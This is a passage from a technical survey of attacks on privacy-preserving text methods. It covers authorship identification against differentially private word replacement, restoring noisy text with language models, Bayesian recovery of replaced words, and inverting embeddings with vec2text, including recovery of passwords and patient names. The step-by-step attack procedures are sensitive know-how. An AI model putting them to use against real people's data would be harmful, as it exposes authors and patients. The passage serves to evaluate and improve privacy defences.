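Both attackers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The table gives their micro-F1 scores as percentages, and every text had the same total budget. On the original texts, the attacker scored 95.0 for Yelp and 38.0 for Enron. Always naming the most prolific author would score 17.5 for Yelp and about 8 for Enron.

| Method and base ε | Yelp, static | Yelp, adaptive | Enron, static | Enron, adaptive |
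|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanText, 1 | 43.2 | 82.9 | 7.3 | 16.5 |
| SanText, 2 | 43.7 | 86.2 | 6.9 | 17.5 |
| SanText, 3 | 45.7 | 82.6 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
| CMP, 1 | 20.2 | 73.5 | 7.0 | 20.9 |
| CMP, 10 | 34.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 | 28.4 |
| CMP, 20 | 55.9 | 84.0 | 14.7 | 33.3 |
| Mahalanobis, 1 | 20.9 | 73.3 | 7.4 | 21.6 |
| Mahalanobis, 10 | 31.2 | 74.0 | 12.2 | 28.9 |
| Mahalanobis, 20 | 50.3 | 80.5 | 13.4 | 30.3 |
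| 1-Diffractor, 0.1 | 46.9 | 88.4 | 8.7 | 26.6 |
| 1-Diffractor, 1 | 71.0 | 92.3 | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| 1-Diffractor, 2 | 81.6 | 93.9 | 13.8 | 37.3 |

No method brought the adaptive attacker's score below 73 on Yelp, and the privacy guarantees at budgets this large are far too weak to rule out such scores. For SanText, the adaptive score on Yelp did not rise consistently with ε, probably because ε affects only the choice of replacement. Whether a common word stays depends on the coin toss, whose odds do not change with ε, so much of an author's style survives equally well at every budget.

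CMP's result at ε = 1 is more surprising, because the output is gibberish. The oil-change review now begins "gwen renewable redeveloped (jacobite cheapo) aus utter risky leopard". A sentiment classifier did no better on such texts than always answering "positive". The static attacker did little better than always naming the most prolific reviewer, but the adaptive attacker picked the right reviewer out of ten almost three times in four. It may have used the reviews' length and punctuation. Some unusual strings, including "cheapo", "jiffylube" and "$40.00", also survived, presumably because they were not in CMP's vocabulary. The experiment did not measure how much each of these clues contributed.

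The same ε has a different effect in each of the four methods, so the base values do not rank them by protection. A fairer comparison uses settings that preserve a similar amount of meaning. SanText at a base value of 3 and 1-Diffractor at 0.1 both produced Yelp reviews whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the originals, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The adaptive attacker scored 82.6 against SanText and 88.4 against 1-Diffractor. This slightly favours SanText, though embedding similarity is a rough measure of meaning.

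On the Enron emails, 1-Diffractor at ε = 2 barely changed the meaning, with a similarity of 0.95. The adaptive attacker scored 37.3, almost the same as on the originals, but the static attacker scored only 13.8. Formatting probably accounts for most of this gap. In the published examples, 1-Diffractor's output is all in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation, and DeBERTa is case-sensitive. Such text would differ from the ordinary emails used to train a static classifier even if every word were original. *I Am No One* (2026), which proposes a style-aware paraphraser, still uses static tests, measuring authorship protection with classifiers trained on original texts.

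The Enron scores are low partly because the attacker was not very good at identifying the senders of even the original emails. It had to choose among 28 candidates using short texts, averaging 77 words, after only one pass through the training data. A better attacker might have correctly attributed many more of the same privatised emails.

### Asking a language model to undo the replacements

A person reading SanText's output can guess that "scant change" in a review of a garage was once "oil change". Meisenbacher and colleagues used a language model to automate such guesses. They assumed an attacker who knows the replacement method and its privacy budget and has three texts resembling the targets. The attacker privatises these three texts, gives the model the noisy and original version of each, and instructs it to "decrypt" a new noisy text, keeping its length and making it coherent.

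They ran this on whole collections with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then attacked the restored texts. The table shows the Yelp scores at each method's smallest and largest budgets.

| Method and base ε | Static, unrestored | Static, GPT | Static, Gemini | Adaptive, unrestored | Adaptive, GPT | Adaptive, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanText, 1 | 43.2 | 32.8 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 79.2 |
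| SanText, 3 | 45.7 | 35.5 | 56.4 | 82.6 | 72.3 | 84.0 |
| CMP, 1 | 20.2 | 11.3 | 23.5 | 73.5 | 25.6 | 34.7 |
| CMP, 20 | 55.9 | 52.5 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 81.7 |
| Mahalanobis, 1 | 20.9 | 11.2 | 21.3 | 73.3 | 26.4 | 34.3 |
| Mahalanobis, 20 | 50.3 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 80.5 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| 1-Diffractor, 0.1 | 46.9 | 59.1 | 61.8 | 88.4 | 80.8 | 89.5 |
| 1-Diffractor, 2 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 86.4 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 93.9 |

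GPT-4o-mini's versions lowered the adaptive attacker's score in every case, and the static attacker's in every case except 1-Diffractor at its two smaller budgets. Gemini's versions mostly raised the static attacker's score, clearly for SanText and 1-Diffractor but only slightly for Mahalanobis. Meisenbacher and colleagues write that Gemini's versions always helped attackers against CMP and Mahalanobis, but in their results the adaptive attacker did worse in all six of those settings. Gemini also returned some of the noisy texts unchanged, which may be why it had less effect than GPT-4o-mini.

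On Enron, GPT-4o-mini raised the static score for every method and budget. For 1-Diffractor at ε = 2, the score rose from 13.8 to 32.7, close to the adaptive attacker's 36.0 on the same restored emails. This fits the formatting explanation, since GPT-4o-mini restores capitals and normal spacing. Meta's open model Llama 3.3 raised the score to 32.1, so an attacker does not need a commercial service.

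Both attackers and authors can use the restoration program. An attacker who has the noisy text can try the attack with and without restoration and use whichever works better, so GPT-4o-mini's low scores offer no protection once the noisy text is public. But an author who restores the text before releasing it keeps the noisy version from attackers. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend this, and suggest privatising at a fairly low ε, trying several language models, and releasing the output of the one that does best on the chosen measures. The formal guarantee still holds because restoration is post-processing.

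There are reasons for caution about this advice. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe an adaptive attacker who privatises the training texts, but do not specify whether that attacker also restores them. If the attacker does not, part of the fall in the adaptive scores comes from a mismatch between the training texts and the targets. They also acknowledge that the language models may have been trained on these public collections. A model that has memorised a review could put back words that the noise removed, and the post-processing argument covers only programs with no access to the original. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might restore considerably more.

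Restoration also adds invented content. From CMP's version of the oil-change review at ε = 1, GPT-4o-mini produced a report on Gwen and her team's "renewable redevelopment project", and Gemini produced text praising a breakfast restaurant. Either text would conceal the reviewer fairly well but would contain nothing useful to a garage.

Meisenbacher and colleagues nevertheless report that restoration often improves the balance between privacy and usefulness, which they define as

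TO = U_p / U_o − P_p / P_o.

U is the score of a classifier doing a useful task, P is the attacker's score, and the subscripts p and o stand for privatised and original text. For Yelp the task is sentiment classification, and about 93% of the reviews are positive, so the stated method counts only the improvement over always answering "positive". But the published figures match the formula without this correction. For CMP at ε = 1 and the adaptive attacker, the reported balance is 0.20, which is 93.2/95.7 − 73.5/95.0. With the correction, U_p is zero and the balance is −0.77. GPT-4o-mini's restoration would still improve the balance to about −0.27, but only by hiding the author better, because the sentiment classifier trained on the restored reviews also did no better than always answering "positive".

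In 2024, Meisenbacher and Matthes had already tried rewriting text a second time after privatising it with DP-BART or DP-Prompt. They privatised 100,000 web texts, fine-tuned a small language model, Flan-T5, to recover the originals, and ran privatised Yelp reviews through it. For DP-BART at ε = 1875, the adaptive attacker's score fell from 70.9 to 39.3, but the static attacker's rose from 22.0 to 27.1. Further training on reviews brought the model's output closer to the original meaning, but both scores were higher, at 48.1 for the adaptive attacker and 40.3 for the static one. The rise in the static score without this further training was unusual. Across eight settings, four of them attempts to infer the gender of Trustpilot reviewers, the model lowered the static score in six and the adaptive score in seven.

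### Spreading the budget unevenly

Splitting ε equally among the words of a text gives "lunch" the same share as a surname. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* tests whether an uneven split protects authors better with the same total ε. It scores each word in five ways: how much information it carries, its part of speech, whether it belongs to a name, how little it resembles the rest of the text, and how much the text's meaning changes without it. Words with a high average score get a smaller share of ε and therefore more noise. The method leaves stop words unchanged.

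The uneven split lowered the adaptive attacker's score in 13 of 18 comparisons, but the reductions for 1-Diffractor were small and inconsistent. On Yelp, switching from an equal split to the uneven one changed its score from 80.9 to 82.4 at a base value of 0.1, from 92.2 to 88.4 at 0.5, and from 92.7 to 92.9 at 1.

DP-BART gained much more: at ε = 1500, the adaptive score on Yelp fell from 67.6 to 38.7. But to apply the uneven split, the researchers had DP-BART rewrite each sentence separately, with only part of the document's budget. Under the same treatment, the score of a classifier that sorted news articles into five topics fell from 92.6 to 32.6. The extra noise in each sentence probably did more to hide the authors than the choice of which words to protect.

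A larger test gave less encouraging results. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* compares an equal split of the privacy budget with five uneven ones, using CMP on 10,000 Yelp reviews. At a total ε of 18.7, or about 0.1 per word, the adaptive attacker's average score was 77.5 with the equal split and between 77.6 and 88.7 with the uneven ones. At the two larger budgets, no uneven split beat the equal one by more than 0.2 points on average.

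YAKE, a program that finds keywords, gave the worst results. At the smallest budget, it also raised the static score from 14.6 to 57.5. Its allocation left much more of the text intact, including about 15% of the personal identifiers, compared with about 1% under the equal split. These scoring methods rate words by their importance to the meaning, but an author's habits may show in words that hardly affect it. The experiment left stop words unaltered, so the attacker could use any habits that show in them however the budget was split.

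### Finding a rewrite by its distance from the source

Meisenbacher and colleagues also measured how close a privatised text stays to its source, with a score they call indistinguishability. For each original, they ranked all the privatised texts in a collection by how close their embeddings were to the original's, and noted the position of its own privatised version. The score is the average position divided by the number of texts. If the correct version came fifth on average in a collection of 100, the score would be 0.05.

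A random ranking would put the correct text halfway down the list on average, so the chance level is about 0.5, although they interpret 1 as strong indistinguishability. On Yelp, with ε = 1, 1-Diffractor scored 0.001, which corresponds to an average position of about 17 among some 17,300 reviews. SanText scored 0.079 (position 1,370, approximately) and CMP scored 0.343 (about 5,900).

An average position can hide a high rate of exact matches. Suppose 90 of 100 rewrites come first in the ranking and the other ten come fiftieth. The average position is 5.9 and the score is 0.059, not far from SanText's, even though the search matched 90% of the texts correctly. Researchers would need to report how often the correct text came first to show how well someone could link documents.

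The score is also a poor guide to author identification. CMP at ε = 1 came fairly close to the chance level for matching, but the adaptive attacker still identified most of the reviewers. When GPT-4o-mini restored SanText's output at ε = 1, the reviews became easier to match to their sources (the score fell from 0.079 to 0.033), but their authors became harder to identify (the adaptive attacker's score fell from 82.9 to 68.6). The restoration may have recovered some of the meaning but replaced the reviewer's style with the model's own.

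### Fifty authors and a constant guess

On the mental health posts, the adaptive attacker scored 23.9 against SanText, CMP and Mahalanobis at every privacy budget and in each of three training runs. The score was the same after either GPT-4o-mini or Gemini restored the text. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned only to predict the most common author.

The numbers fit that conclusion. A tenth of the 709 posts makes a test set of 71, and 17 correct answers out of 71 is 23.94%. An attacker who always named the most prolific writer would get exactly this score if that person wrote 17 of the test posts. That writer's share of the whole collection corresponds to 11 or 12 test posts, but a random split could plausibly produce 17.

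The attack on the original posts also scored 23.94, no better than the constant guess. The classifier cannot have named the same person every time, because it scored between 11 and 27 on the altered versions when used as the static attacker. It had fewer than 640 training posts for 50 writers, some of whom had written only eight posts in all.

An attacker who always gives the same answer would score 23.94 whether a method changed nothing or deleted every word. The adaptive scores therefore don't show how well any of the methods protected these writers. They also make P_p / P_o always equal 1, so privacy has no effect on the balance. For CMP at ε = 1, the reported balance of −0.12 reflects only a fall from 71.8 to 63.4 in the score of a classifier that sorts the posts by condition. After GPT-4o-mini restored the posts, that classifier scored 53.5, which should give a balance of −0.26, but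 the published figure is still −0.12. The calculation appears to have used the unrestored posts' score by mistake.

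## Recovering the original words from their replacements

After word-by-word replacement, an attacker can try to guess the original word at each position in the privatised text. Researchers score such attacks by their success rate, the share of attacked words guessed exactly. A language model can restore a whole noisy text at once, as in the experiments of Meisenbacher and colleagues, but its results do not show how well the best possible attacker would do. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out to calculate this for two replacement methods, SanText+ and CusText+.

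*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduced CusText and a variant, CusText+. SanText can replace a word with any other word in the vocabulary, so at small budgets most replacements are unrelated to the original. CusText sorts the vocabulary into fixed groups of 20 similar words and uses the exponential mechanism to draw each word's replacement from its own group, which includes the word itself. CusText+ also leaves stop words unchanged, and both versions keep any word missing from their vocabulary, except numbers. At ε = 1, a sentiment classifier on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, was right 70% of the time with CusText and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, with SanText.

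The guarantee is narrower, though, because it covers only pairs of words in the same group. Every replacement reveals the group, however small ε is. If a group contains twenty diseases, anyone who reads the output knows the writer named a disease. By its formula, CusText keeps a word in a group of this size unchanged with a probability of at most 1 / (1 + 19 · exp(−ε/2)), which is 5% when ε is close to 0, 8% at ε = 1, 28% at ε = 4 and 89% at ε = 10.

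### Three older attacks

*Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (Qu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested nearest-neighbour search on noisy word embeddings. The attacker looks up the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest to the noisy one. On SST-2, this recovered 1.5% of the tokens when the metric privacy parameter was 50, 34% at 100 and 95% at 175. Madlib does the same lookup before it releases a word, so the attack succeeds exactly when Madlib would have returned the original word.

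If the method releases a word instead of an embedding, that word's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero, so the attacker guesses that nothing has changed. The attacker ignores the surrounding text and the fact that some words are much more common than others.

Libraries that cannot publish modern novels because of copyright might publish BERT's embeddings of them for researchers to analyse. In *InvBERT*, Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021) tested whether readers could recover the novels from those embeddings. They trained a small network to turn each token's embedding back into the token, and it rebuilt about 97% of sentences without an error. With 1% of the training data, it rebuilt about 65%. The embeddings had no added noise, so these figures don't measure how well differential privacy protects text.

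An attacker can train the same kind of model on privatised text to map replacement tokens to their originals. The model can learn from its examples which words are common, but it also has to learn the replacement probabilities from them, even though the method's designers have already published those probabilities. Tong and colleagues also object that the model translates tokens one at a time and makes too little use of context.

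The third attack, which Yue and colleagues used on SanText, relies on context alone. The attacker masks each word of the privatised text in turn and has BERT predict what belongs in its place. Masking a word removes the best clue to the original, which is the original itself if the method left the word unchanged. The attacker also ignores the replacement probabilities, and many of the surrounding words have themselves been replaced.

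The mask attack can make a method look much safer than it is. Chen and colleagues tried CusText with groups of only five words. At ε = 0.001, all five are almost equally likely to be chosen as the replacement, so about one word in five stays the same, and an attacker who assumes that nothing has changed recovers about 20% of the words. The mask attack gave protection levels of up to 0.96, which would mean that an attacker recovers only about 4%.

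*Spend Your Budget Wisely* reports a similar failure on Yelp reviews privatised with 1-Diffractor. As the base ε rose from 0.1 to 1, the privatised review went from being the 111th closest text to its original, on average, to being the second closest, but the mask attack's success rate stayed at 0.3%. The researchers also used a looser test that accepted a prediction if it matched any word in the original review, so an attacker can score well by predicting "the". The success rate on this test was about 12% and also changed little with ε.

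### The best possible guess

Suppose the attacker sees the released word y and wants the original x. If they guess candidate x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, their chance of being right is

p₁ · Pr(x₁ | y) + p₂ · Pr(x₂ | y) + …

This is an average of the probabilities Pr(x | y), so it can't exceed the largest of them. The attacker does best by always guessing the candidate with the highest probability. Bayes' rule gives that probability as

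Pr(x | y) = Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) / Pr(y).

Pr(y) is the same for every candidate original word x, so the attacker can ignore it and choose the x that maximises Pr(y | x) · Pr(x). The first factor is the chance that the method turns x into y, which anyone can work out from the published method. The second is how often people write x in this kind of text.

Take a collection of medical notes in which the released word is "sanatorium" and there are three possible originals. The numbers are made up.

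| Possible original | How often people write it | Chance that it becomes "sanatorium" | Product | Probability given "sanatorium" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.60 |
| clinic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.36 |
| sanatorium | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The patient wrote "hospital", which was replaced with "sanatorium" in the privatised note. Nearest-neighbour search picks "sanatorium" as the original word, which would be wrong 96% of the time that "sanatorium" appears in the privatised notes. Bayes' rule correctly picks "hospital" because it also accounts for how often people write each word. "Sanatorium" is the word most likely to come out as "sanatorium", but hardly anyone writes it, so most of its appearances in the privatised notes are replacements for other words.

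The attacker can also use the rest of the privatised sentence, c. The rule is then to choose the x that maximises

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y).

Suppose the surrounding words in a different note are three times as likely to appear with "clinic" as with either of the other two candidates. The product for "clinic" rises to 0.252, which exceeds the 0.140 for "hospital", so the attacker changes their guess to "clinic".

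### From the formula to a working attack

A real attacker does not know how often their targets use each word, so Tong and colleagues give the attacker a separate sample of 1,000 similar sentences in which to count word frequencies. Because some candidates never occur in such a small sample, the attacker adds a small constant (one divided by the number of tokens in the sample) to every frequency. If none of the candidates occur in the sample, the attacker chooses the one most likely to produce y. Against SanText+ at ε = 3.2 on SST-2, this raised the success rate from 0.68 to 0.84.

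The context term is harder to estimate because c is a whole string of words, and almost every string is unique. Tong and colleagues estimate it with a BERT classifier. The attacker privatises each sentence in the sample 100 times to produce many privatised sentences with known originals. For each released word, the attacker pairs the privatised sentence with a copy in which their best context-free guess replaces that word. The label is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise, and extra examples keep the two labels balanced. After training, the attacker takes the ten best context-free candidates for a word, multiplies each candidate's score by the classifier's probability for label 1, and picks the candidate with the highest result.

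The classifier's output is used in place of Pr(c | x, y). It estimates how likely the candidate is to be right, which already depends partly on how common the word is, so the combined score does not exactly match the formula.

Tong and colleagues find the upper limit on success without context by applying the rule with the true word frequencies of the attacked sentences. No attacker who looks at one released word at a time can expect to do better. To estimate the limit with context, they also train the classifier on the attacked sentences themselves, with 30 privatised versions of each. A real attacker would lack this knowledge, but a better classifier might still exceed the estimate. They leave calculating an exact limit as an open problem.

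### What the attacks recovered

Tong and colleagues experimented on SST-2, news articles from AGNEWS, questions and passages from QNLI, and Yelp reviews. From each collection, they privatised 20,000 sentences and attacked 3,000 words for CusText+ and 1,000 for SanText+. They counted only words that the method treats as sensitive. The table shows the results for CusText+ on SST-2 at ε = 4.0.

| Attack | Success rate |
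|---|---|
| InvBERT, the best older attack | about 0.34 |
| Bayes' rule without context | about 0.48 |
| Bayes' rule with context | 0.503 |
| Approximate limit with context | 0.525 |

The first two rates are calculated from the reported relative gains over InvBERT, which were 46.4% for the attack with context and 39.2% for the one without. The attack with context raised the recovery rate from 0.34 to 0.50, or 16 more words in every hundred. Most of that improvement came from word frequencies and the published replacement probabilities, and context added only two or three words in every hundred.

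Context helped more against SanText+, where each released word has over 15,000 possible originals, than against CusText+, where each has 20. At ε = 2.0 on SST-2, the limit was 30% higher with context than without it. Under SanText+, the released word reveals less about the original, so the neighbouring words matter more.

Nearest-neighbour search did badly at small budgets. Against CusText+ at ε = 1.0 on AGNEWS, it recovered under 9% of the words, about a third as many as InvBERT. This fits the formula for CusText, under which at most 8% of words stay unchanged at that budget. At large budgets it caught up with the Bayesian attacks, because the privatisation methods then keep most words and the best guess is usually that a word hasn't changed.

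Tong and colleagues also attacked the personal names in Yelp reviews. At ε = 1.0, the limit without context was 41.5% higher than the success rate of nearest-neighbour search, and the limit with context was 96.1% higher than that of InvBERT. Both limits assume an idealised attacker who knows the true frequencies. The percentages are relative increases, so nearly doubling a low success rate may still leave most of the names hidden.

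### Words that CusText+ never replaced

*InferDPT* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearest-neighbour search recovered 40% of the words from CusText+ at ε = 0.01, even though differential privacy at that setting lets the probability of any output differ by only about 1% between two inputs it covers. Elsewhere, the paper reports that CusText+ and SanText+ protected only "over 40%" of the documents, which would put recovery closer to 60%.

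*InferDPT* attributes the recovery to the small groups, which make it likely that a word is replaced by itself. But at ε = 0.01, a group of 20 explains only about 5% recovery. Most of the recovered words were almost certainly ones that CusText+ does not replace, namely stop words and words outside its vocabulary. *InferDPT* also names unreplaced proper nouns as a cause. The privacy guarantee never applied to these words, but a user who saw ε = 0.01 could easily think that it did.

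*InferDPT* proposes a replacement method, RANTEXT, that builds a new list of candidates each time it replaces a word, instead of using fixed groups. It adds random noise to the word's embedding and measures how far the noise has moved it. Every word within that distance of the original becomes a candidate, and the exponential mechanism picks one, favouring those closest to the original. The list usually has many more than 20 candidates. RANTEXT exempts no words, not even stop words, and it deletes any token outside a vocabulary of 11,000, which removes many names. In one example, "Sam lives in downtown Boston" became "Lin living at city Barcelona" at ε = 2 and "Ben lives at urban Boston" at ε = 10.

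The user sends text privatised this way to a large commercial chatbot, which writes a continuation. A small model on the user's own computer then adapts the continuation to the real text.

The table shows the share of words that nearest-neighbour search recovered from a collection of financial news and earnings calls.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanText+ | 37% | 40% | 40% |
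| CusText+ | 51% | 70% | 91% |
| RANTEXT | 6% | 9% | 20% |

SanText+ barely responds to ε, probably because its random choice of whether to privatise a common word does not depend on ε. RANTEXT does far better than either, but its formal guarantee is limited. The proof compares only words within a single candidate list, which is centred on the original word, so it does not bound how much the choice of list reveals.

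The tests of RANTEXT were also fairly weak. *InferDPT* tried nearest-neighbour search, the mask attack and a prompt asking GPT-4 to recover each word. GPT-4 recovered 22% of the words at ε = 10. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, largely by the same researchers, tests the Bayesian attacks only on SanText+ and CusText+. An attacker could estimate RANTEXT's replacement probabilities by running it many times on each word, then apply Bayes' rule as before.

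### What the attacker needs to know

Like the adaptive attacks on authorship, the Bayesian attacks assume that the attacker knows the replacement method and its ε. They also depend on a sample of similar text. The sample can be small. Against CusText+ at ε = 4.0 on SST-2, the attack that uses context succeeded on 47% of words with about 200 sentences and 51% with about 1,600. The kind of text matters more than the amount. When Tong and colleagues attacked QNLI using film reviews as the sample, their attacks were only "comparable" to the older ones. A company that receives thousands of prompts about tax returns could easily find similar text, but someone attacking a single unusual document might struggle to.

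An attacker who can get the same text privatised repeatedly needs no sample. CusText gives the original word a higher probability than any other, so it eventually becomes the most frequent output. Chen and colleagues found that identifying "alice" with 95% confidence takes 1,190 copies at ε = 1 and 6 at ε = 8. With embeddings designed to bring synonyms together, "car" took 420,000 copies at ε = 1 but "alice" only 1,700, because a name has no real synonyms. This weakness follows from composition, since every new copy uses the privacy budget again. A user's software can avoid it by storing the first privatised version and always sending that one.

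*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Bayesian attacks to test a language model that deletes or generalises private details. The model's output can differ in length from the original, so the attack first aligns the tokens of the two texts and then concentrates on those that differ. A real attacker would not have the original to align. The attacker would also have to estimate how likely the model is to rephrase a word in a given way, because no table of these probabilities is published, and the attack's success depends on how accurate those estimates are.

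*DP-Fusion* (2025) avoids alignment by giving the attacker a list of possible secrets, one of which was in the original document. The attacker uses a language model to score how well the released paraphrase fits each secret, and picks the best fit. This is close to Bayes' rule with all the secrets assumed equally likely. Picking from a list is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary, so the attack's success rates are not comparable with those for SanText+.

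*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomises characters instead of words. Each character stays the same with probability 1 − γ and otherwise changes to a different one chosen at random. If a word is a random string of n characters, the attacker's best guess is normally the released string itself, which is correct with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ. With γ = 0.3, that is about 12% for six characters. This calculation suits a booking reference better than an ordinary word, because anyone can see that "hospitsl" was "hospital". The method relies on ordinary words being recoverable, since it instructs the language model that receives the prompt to restore the text before doing the task.

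### Recovered words and harm to people

The success rate counts every attacked word equally, so a rate of 0.50 does not mean that the attacker has recovered half of a person's sensitive information. An attacker using Bayes' rule maximises the rate by favouring common words. In the medical notes, this attacker guesses "hospital" whenever they see "sanatorium", so they never find the few patients who actually wrote "sanatorium". Nearest-neighbour search would find half of them. Rare words, such as surnames and drug names, are often the ones an author most wants to hide, and an attacker looking for them would need a rule that gives more credit for finding a rare word.

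Word recovery also has a chance level, which can be high. An attacker who knew how often patients write each word could guess "hospital" without reading any notes and be right 70% of the time. Seeing "sanatorium" lowers the attacker's confidence in that guess to 60%.

Counting exact matches can also understate the harm. An attacker who guesses "chemotherapy" when the patient wrote "radiotherapy" has failed by this measure but has still learned that the patient probably has cancer. But a correctly recovered name may not be the author's, since a name in a Yelp review could easily be the waiter's.

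## Recovering whole sentences from embeddings

Some systems store or release a text's embedding instead of its words. A hospital that wants to search its notes by meaning can embed each note and send only the embeddings to a vector database, a hosted service that finds the stored embeddings closest to a query. The service returns the matching note's number, and the hospital looks up the words on its own computers. Some of the rewriting methods described earlier also release only a noisy embedding. These arrangements protect the author only if nobody can turn the embedding back into words.

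Nearest-neighbour search can undo the noise on a single word's embedding because an attacker can check every word in the vocabulary. There are too many possible sentences to list, so an attacker has to search for the right one without checking them all.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

The best-known search is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, designed for an attacker who holds an embedding and can use the model that produced it. Any customer of a commercial embedding service can do the latter. If e is the stolen embedding and φ is the embedding model, the attacker wants the text x that maximises

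cos(φ(x), e),

the cosine similarity between the text's own embedding and the stolen one. The attack runs as follows.

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from e.
2. The attacker embeds the guess.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's embedding from e.
4. A second language model takes both embeddings, the difference and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text. The attacker returns to step 2 with this text.

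The second model was trained on many wrong guesses paired with the right text, so it can translate a difference between embeddings into a change of wording. The attack is cheap to prepare. At 2023 prices, embedding five million passages of 70 tokens with OpenAI's service cost about $35, and the slowest model took two days to train on four graphics processors.

Morris and colleagues tried to recover 32-token Wikipedia passages from embeddings made by GTR, an open embedding model, and counted a success only when the output was identical to the original. The first guess was never right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages, or 92.0% when the attacker kept several candidate texts in each round instead of one. Two older attacks had recovered about half of the words but no complete passage.

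Longer passages are much harder to recover exactly. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the exact recovery rate was 60.9% on web passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% on passages of about 81 tokens. Reconstructions of the longer passages still shared most of their words with the originals.

An attacker who inverts a clean embedding can also check the result by embedding the recovered text and comparing it with the original embedding. Different texts rarely have the same embedding, so a cosine similarity of exactly 1 practically confirms the guess. An attacker who guesses who wrote a text has no such check.

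### How the scores disagree

One of the Wikipedia examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. Suppose the sensitive facts are his name, his full date of birth and his birthplace. The table shows four rounds of vec2text, with word overlap measured without punctuation.

| Round | Birth details in the guess | Cosine similarity | Word overlap (F1) | Exact match | Sensitive facts recovered |
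|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | 0.85 | 0.54 | no | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | 0.99 | 0.84 | no | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen | 0.99 | 1.00 | no | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | 3 of 3 |

Researchers measure word overlap with the F1 score described earlier, counting shared words instead of correct attributions. They also use BLEU, which accounts for word order by counting shared sequences of words. In both metrics, matching "the" counts as much as matching a surname.

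Between the first two rounds, the cosine similarity rose from 0.85 to 0.99, but the attacker learned neither of the two missing facts. The third round recovered both, while the rounded similarity stayed at 0.99. Its output still failed on exact match because it lacked a comma. Cosine similarity is also what the attack optimises, so a high value is partly a result of the method.

Exact match can considerably understate the harm. Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of clinical notes, each cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of the patients' real ones. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names. Word overlap can also overstate the harm. In one note, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson", which barely affects the overlap but could send an attacker after the wrong person.

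### Repeating the attack on other texts and models

A later test supports the 92% figure. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the published GTR attack on 1,000 passages of 32 tokens and recovered 94% exactly. On OpenAI embeddings of passages of about 81 tokens, they recovered 8.1%. They used the original trained attack models, so they confirmed the measurements but did not repeat the training.

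They also found that the attack depends heavily on text length. A model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token passages exactly. The original 60.9% came from a separate model for short texts, which Morris and colleagues had not released. An attacker who doesn't know the length could run several such models and keep the guess with the highest cosine similarity.

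Seputis and colleagues then tried passwords from a leaked collection, which have little meaning to help an attacker. Vec2text exactly recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from OpenAI's embeddings. It recovered none from GTR embeddings. "Sandy13" counted as easy and "huevos1998" as medium. For passwords like these, an attacker might do better by embedding a long list of common passwords and looking for a match.

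Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and retrained it for GTR. They tested 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share recovered exactly, after stripping whitespace and ignoring capitalisation.

| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
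|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", and none came from patient records. Many probably share stock openings like "What are the symptoms of", so the attack needs the embedding for fewer words. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

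The attacks differed between the two studies, so these lower rates don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. Both studies tested the same model, GTR, but exact recovery of Wikipedia text was 92% for Morris and colleagues and 9% for Elaasar and Lopes. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate, whereas Morris and colleagues used fifty rounds and several candidates. Elaasar and Lopes also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, which may have hurt performance on such short texts, as it did for Seputis and colleagues. An attacker who used more rounds and candidates would probably recover more than the 47.4% they achieved.

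### Attackers with less preparation or less access

Training vec2text for a new embedding model takes millions of examples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this with ZSinvert, which works on any embedding model the attacker can query. An ordinary language model proposes ways to continue a sentence, one token at a time. At each step, the attacker embeds the partial sentences and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

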